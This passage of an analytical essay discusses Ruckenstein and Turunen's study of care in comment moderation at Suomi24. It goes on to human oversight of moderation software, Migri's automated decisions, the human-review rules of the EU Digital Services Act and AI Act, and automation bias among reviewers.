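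The bigger challenge to Ruckenstein and Turunen is that software might provide some of the care. Rantasila and colleagues propose a program that detects the tone of a comment and advises the writer to revise it before posting. Cho, Liu and colleagues, in *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?*, set out ways to evaluate models that moderate by talking to people. In *Beyond Moderation*, a Stanford working paper, an AI drafts statements that everyone in a political discussion might accept, and the participants vote on successive versions.

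These systems challenge the first premise, which assumes that moderators do the interacting. A language model could read the whole thread for people caring for elderly parents, detect the woman's remark in the middle of the night, send her the number of a crisis line and alert a moderator. She would get more attention than Suomi24's two moderators could give her from their queue. She might not welcome it from a machine, though. Barr reports in *Tackling misleading incivility online* that users generally trust human moderators more than AI systems.

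## How the article bears on debates about human oversight

Even where software can do some of the caring, many campaigners still want people involved in moderation, and European law provides for it. This is usually called human oversight, in which people supervise, correct or overrule an automated system. A system has a "human in the loop" if a person takes part in some or all of its decisions. Neither term specifies what the person does, and Ruckenstein and Turunen's article is mainly useful on that point.

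### Three jobs for people

People who work beside moderation software can do at least three jobs, and many moderators do more than one of them.

| Job | What the person does | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|
| Approving decisions | Confirms or overturns the software's verdict on a post | That post |
| Supplying training decisions | Judges posts that the software then learns from | Similar posts in future |
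| Looking after the system | Watches how the software, the rules and the conversations work together | Settings, rules, staffing and the way moderators treat users |

Care mainly requires people to look after the system, and the system has to include the people whose conversations are moderated. A moderator can approve hundreds of verdicts, and train a model with every click, without learning anything about those people. An engineer who retunes the model every week is looking after the software, but may never read a thread.

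FanBase came fairly close to giving its in-house moderators this wider job. Its head of policy told Roberts and colleagues that he wanted moderators to think like federal judges, who settle the case in front of them but can also strike down a bad law. Another employee said the moderation team, rather than the company, made the rules. At Facebook, a moderator with that power could have restored the Psoriasis Association's page and then questioned the rule on nudity.

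### How other researchers cite the article

Researchers cite the article in this debate, though not always for its main argument. Waterschoot and van den Bosch (2023), in *Hybrid moderation in the newsroom*, cite it for the claims that AI should ideally support the moderator's decisions and that only the moderator should take the final decision on publishing a comment. The first claim agrees with the project's final report. The second is hard to reconcile with the moderators' hope of handing repetitive cleaning to machines, because software that does this cleaning has to take some final decisions. It is also stricter than the practice at NU.nl, the Dutch news site that supplied the data, where a filter handles toxic comments automatically and moderators check the uncertain ones.

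Waterschoot and van den Bosch's tool suggests comments for moderators to feature at the top of the page. The average article had 278 comments, of which moderators featured about three, so good candidates were hard to find. Four of the site's moderators judged a mixture of recommended and randomly chosen comments without knowing which were which. For all but one article, they found at least one recommended comment worth featuring.

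This is closer to care than most moderation software, because the moderator decides and the aim is to encourage people. But the model tended to miss comments by people whom moderators had rarely featured, and comments with few likes. The comments it wrongly missed had three likes on average, compared with 37 for those it correctly recommended. A moderator who relied on the list would keep rewarding regulars and overlook newcomers, who probably need the encouragement more.

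Blackwell cites the article only in passing, in a list of studies mainly about the outsourced "shadow workforce" that reviews content for platforms. That description fits Roberts's research better than the Finnish study, although some guests at the Helsinki workshop came from firms that sell moderation services.

Blackwell's own findings matter more here than the citation. She held participatory design workshops, in which people help develop solutions as well as answer questions. The 33 participants came from technology companies and civil society, and ranged from part-time moderators to corporate vice presidents. They wanted moderation to be principled, proactive, transparent and accountable, as well as consistent and attentive to context. Blackwell concludes that companies fail to provide such moderation partly because they exploit workers, spend too little on safety and try to govern the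 world with one set of rules.

Her appeal to care is about solidarity among workers rather than how moderators treat a conversation. Workshops with 33 people can't show how common these failures are. If her diagnosis is right, though, adding a reviewer at the end of the process will achieve little on a platform whose owner won't pay for the reviewer's time.

### Ruckenstein's later work

In their 2020 report, Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi discuss the repair work at Suomi24 alongside automation in the Finnish public sector. One of their cases is Migri, the Finnish Immigration Service, which made 104,000 decisions in 2019. Migri planned to fully automate only straightforward decisions in the applicant's favour. People would still handle refusals and any case that needed discretion or a conversation with the applicant, so asylum decisions could not be fully automated.

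The plan still left many decisions to the machine. About 87 percent of Migri's 71,000 residence permit decisions were positive, and so were a similar share of its almost 12,000 citizenship decisions. Together, these came to roughly 72,000 positive decisions, about 70 percent of the total, though some were surely not straightforward.

Suomi24's model can reject posts by itself. Under Migri's rule, it could still accept posts by itself but would have to pass every rejection to a person. If it rejected 2 percent of posts, as Yle's system did, a moderator would have about 6,900 to check each month. At a minute each, this would take 115 hours, which is less than one full-time job, so the forum could probably afford it.

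But the rule would protect only the person who wrote the post. Granting someone a residence permit rarely hurts anyone else, while accepting a cruel post hurts the person it is aimed at. A forum that borrowed Migri's rule would therefore still need someone to review the posts the model accepts.

Migri's telephone service is a more encouraging example. Before the agency introduced chatbots in May 2018, only about 20 percent of calls got through. The figure then rose to about 80 percent, according to Migri, because many of the calls had been routine. Automation made it easier to reach a person, much as the Finnish moderators had hoped it would in their own work. But Migri also wanted 90 percent of its interactions to go through self-service channels by the end of 2020, so it was probably not trying to give people more time to talk.

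In her short opinion column *Time to re‑humanize algorithmic systems*, Ruckenstein (2022) takes up the word "re‑humanize" from the article's title and asks researchers to pay more attention to the people who build, train, supervise and live with algorithmic systems. She rejects the idea that machines "could or should ever work autonomously", and her research group avoids the term "artificial intelligence" because it suggests a power that needs no people.

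The claim that software should not run without people is stronger than the claim that it cannot. Software can run unwatched for long stretches, but the results can be bad for users, as when messages vanished from Suomi24. Ruckenstein also warns that developers who try to make technology more human often end up expecting people to fit into the machine's processes. A reviewer who spends all day confirming the software's verdicts is a good example.

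In her 2023 book, *The Feel of Algorithms*, Ruckenstein applies the contrast between choice and care to ordinary users. According to Co-liberative Computing's chapter summary, the part on friction is about people's irritation with systems that misjudge them, such as when a single search leads to weeks of irrelevant advertisements. In the last main chapter, Ruckenstein criticises a logic of choice in which people are expected to adapt and are blamed if they can't. She proposes shared responsibility instead, with systems that people can correct.

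The person choosing is also the person the system affects, as in the clinic Mol studied. This gives users a part in oversight. Staff learn from users' complaints what to repair, as they did at Suomi24.

Feher (2024), in *Minna Ruckenstein, The Feel of Algorithms*, admires how the book pairs choice with care, which she reads as personal and technological responsibility. She also objects that the research mostly reflects a professional elite and more experienced users. That is a problem if irritation is to guide repairs, because people who complain fluently will tend to get their problems fixed first.

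### What European law requires

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's 2022 law on online services, requires human involvement when users complain about a moderation decision, but it doesn't require a person to check a post before software removes it. Users have six months to challenge a decision free of charge, and they can also complain about a decision to leave something up. Under Article 20(6), platforms must decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", and not by automated means alone.

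Small firms are exempt. The Act's preamble also says that a newspaper's comment section may be only a side feature of its main service, in which case the newspaper doesn't count as a platform. The rule is therefore more likely to cover a forum like Suomi24 than the comments at *Iltalehti*.

In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue that "supervision" means overseeing the complaint-handling system as a whole, so humans don't have to read every complaint. They cite the preamble, which says that complaint-handling "systems" must be subject to human review. They want a smaller, better-paid workforce to check representative samples of decisions, find out why the software flagged a post, and use what they learn to improve the software. They make an exception for people who lose their accounts,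 who they think should generally be able to communicate with a human.

Suppose Suomi24's staff read 1,000 randomly chosen posts a month that the model had accepted, which would take about 17 hours. If 30 of them should have been removed, the staff could estimate that 2 to 4 percent of all accepted posts were mistakes, which they can't learn from their usual queue. But the cruel post in the thread for people looking after elderly parents would have about a 1 in 300 chance of being in the sample. Griffin and Stallman have a good plan for looking after the software, but moderation based on care would still need people to read the threads.

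*Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) gives eight recommendations that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, published in July. One is that users should be able to appeal and explain the context, and that human moderators should decide the appeal promptly. EFF also wants automation to help moderators rather than replace them, and companies to audit their systems regularly for bias. It cites leaked documents from Meta, Facebook's owner, according to which algorithms meant to detect terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77 percent of the time.

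Griffin and Stallman think that human review of every contested decision is impractical, and point out that YouTube removed 1.16 billion comments in three months. How impractical it is depends on how many people appeal. If one removal in 1,000 led to an appeal and each appeal took five minutes, about 215 full-time reviewers could handle them. At one in 100, YouTube would need 2,150. Complaints about videos and about posts left up would add to this, but Griffin and Stallman say Facebook has 15,000 moderators. EFF's demand looks practical for comments, at least while appeals are rare. The part of its list closest to care is letting users explain themselves.

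EFF also asks lawmakers not to pass laws that effectively require automated moderation. The European Union may already have passed such laws. Enarsson (2025) concludes in *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised* that the new EU rules effectively mandate advanced moderation that combines automation with human oversight.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act has a more detailed rule on oversight. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. The rule doesn't cover comment moderation, because content moderation isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The European Parliament tried to add the systems that recommend posts on social media, which are separate from moderation systems, but dropped the proposal in the final negotiations. The European Commission could still add moderation later.

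The list does include AI that helps authorities examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits. Article 14 could therefore apply to Migri, unless its software only follows rules that people have written, because the Act doesn't count such software as AI. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them.

### Reviewers who agree with the machine

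All of these arrangements rely on reviewers being willing and able to disagree with the software. Griffin and Stallman doubt that reviewers often do disagree. People tend to defer to decision-making software, a habit known as automation bias, and moderators with strict quotas have little time to do anything else. Giving them more complaints to review is therefore likely to produce more rubber-stamping. It could even make matters worse, because the platform can tell the user that a person has looked at the case.

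Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on those systems. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it automatically produces a score that plays a determining role in a lender's decision. By the same reasoning, a platform shouldn't be able to turn an automated decision into a human one by having someone click "approve". But neither rule gives a moderator more time, and knowing about a bias often isn't enough to overcome it.

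The idea of care answers the complaint about time in that a site can't follow it without giving moderators time. A moderator who has read the whole thread also has her own grounds for disagreeing with the machine. But employers may not be willing to pay for this. HIIG's researchers note that automation doesn't always give people the extra time for difficult decisions that it was supposed to. Ruckenstein and Turunen's interviews also support the objection.

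Care does less to prevent moderators from deferring to software. If the software is right 99 times out of 100, even an attentive moderator may stop looking for its mistakes. The disagreements in Barnoy's small, hand-picked comparison show that deference isn't inevitable.

A site could reduce the problem by hiding the software's decision until the moderator has made her own, much as Waterschoot and van den Bosch hid which comments their system had recommended. It could also slip into the queue some posts that the software is known to have misjudged, and count how many the moderators catch. Both measures take time, because moderators have to judge some posts from scratch, and neither requires them to care about the people who wrote the posts.
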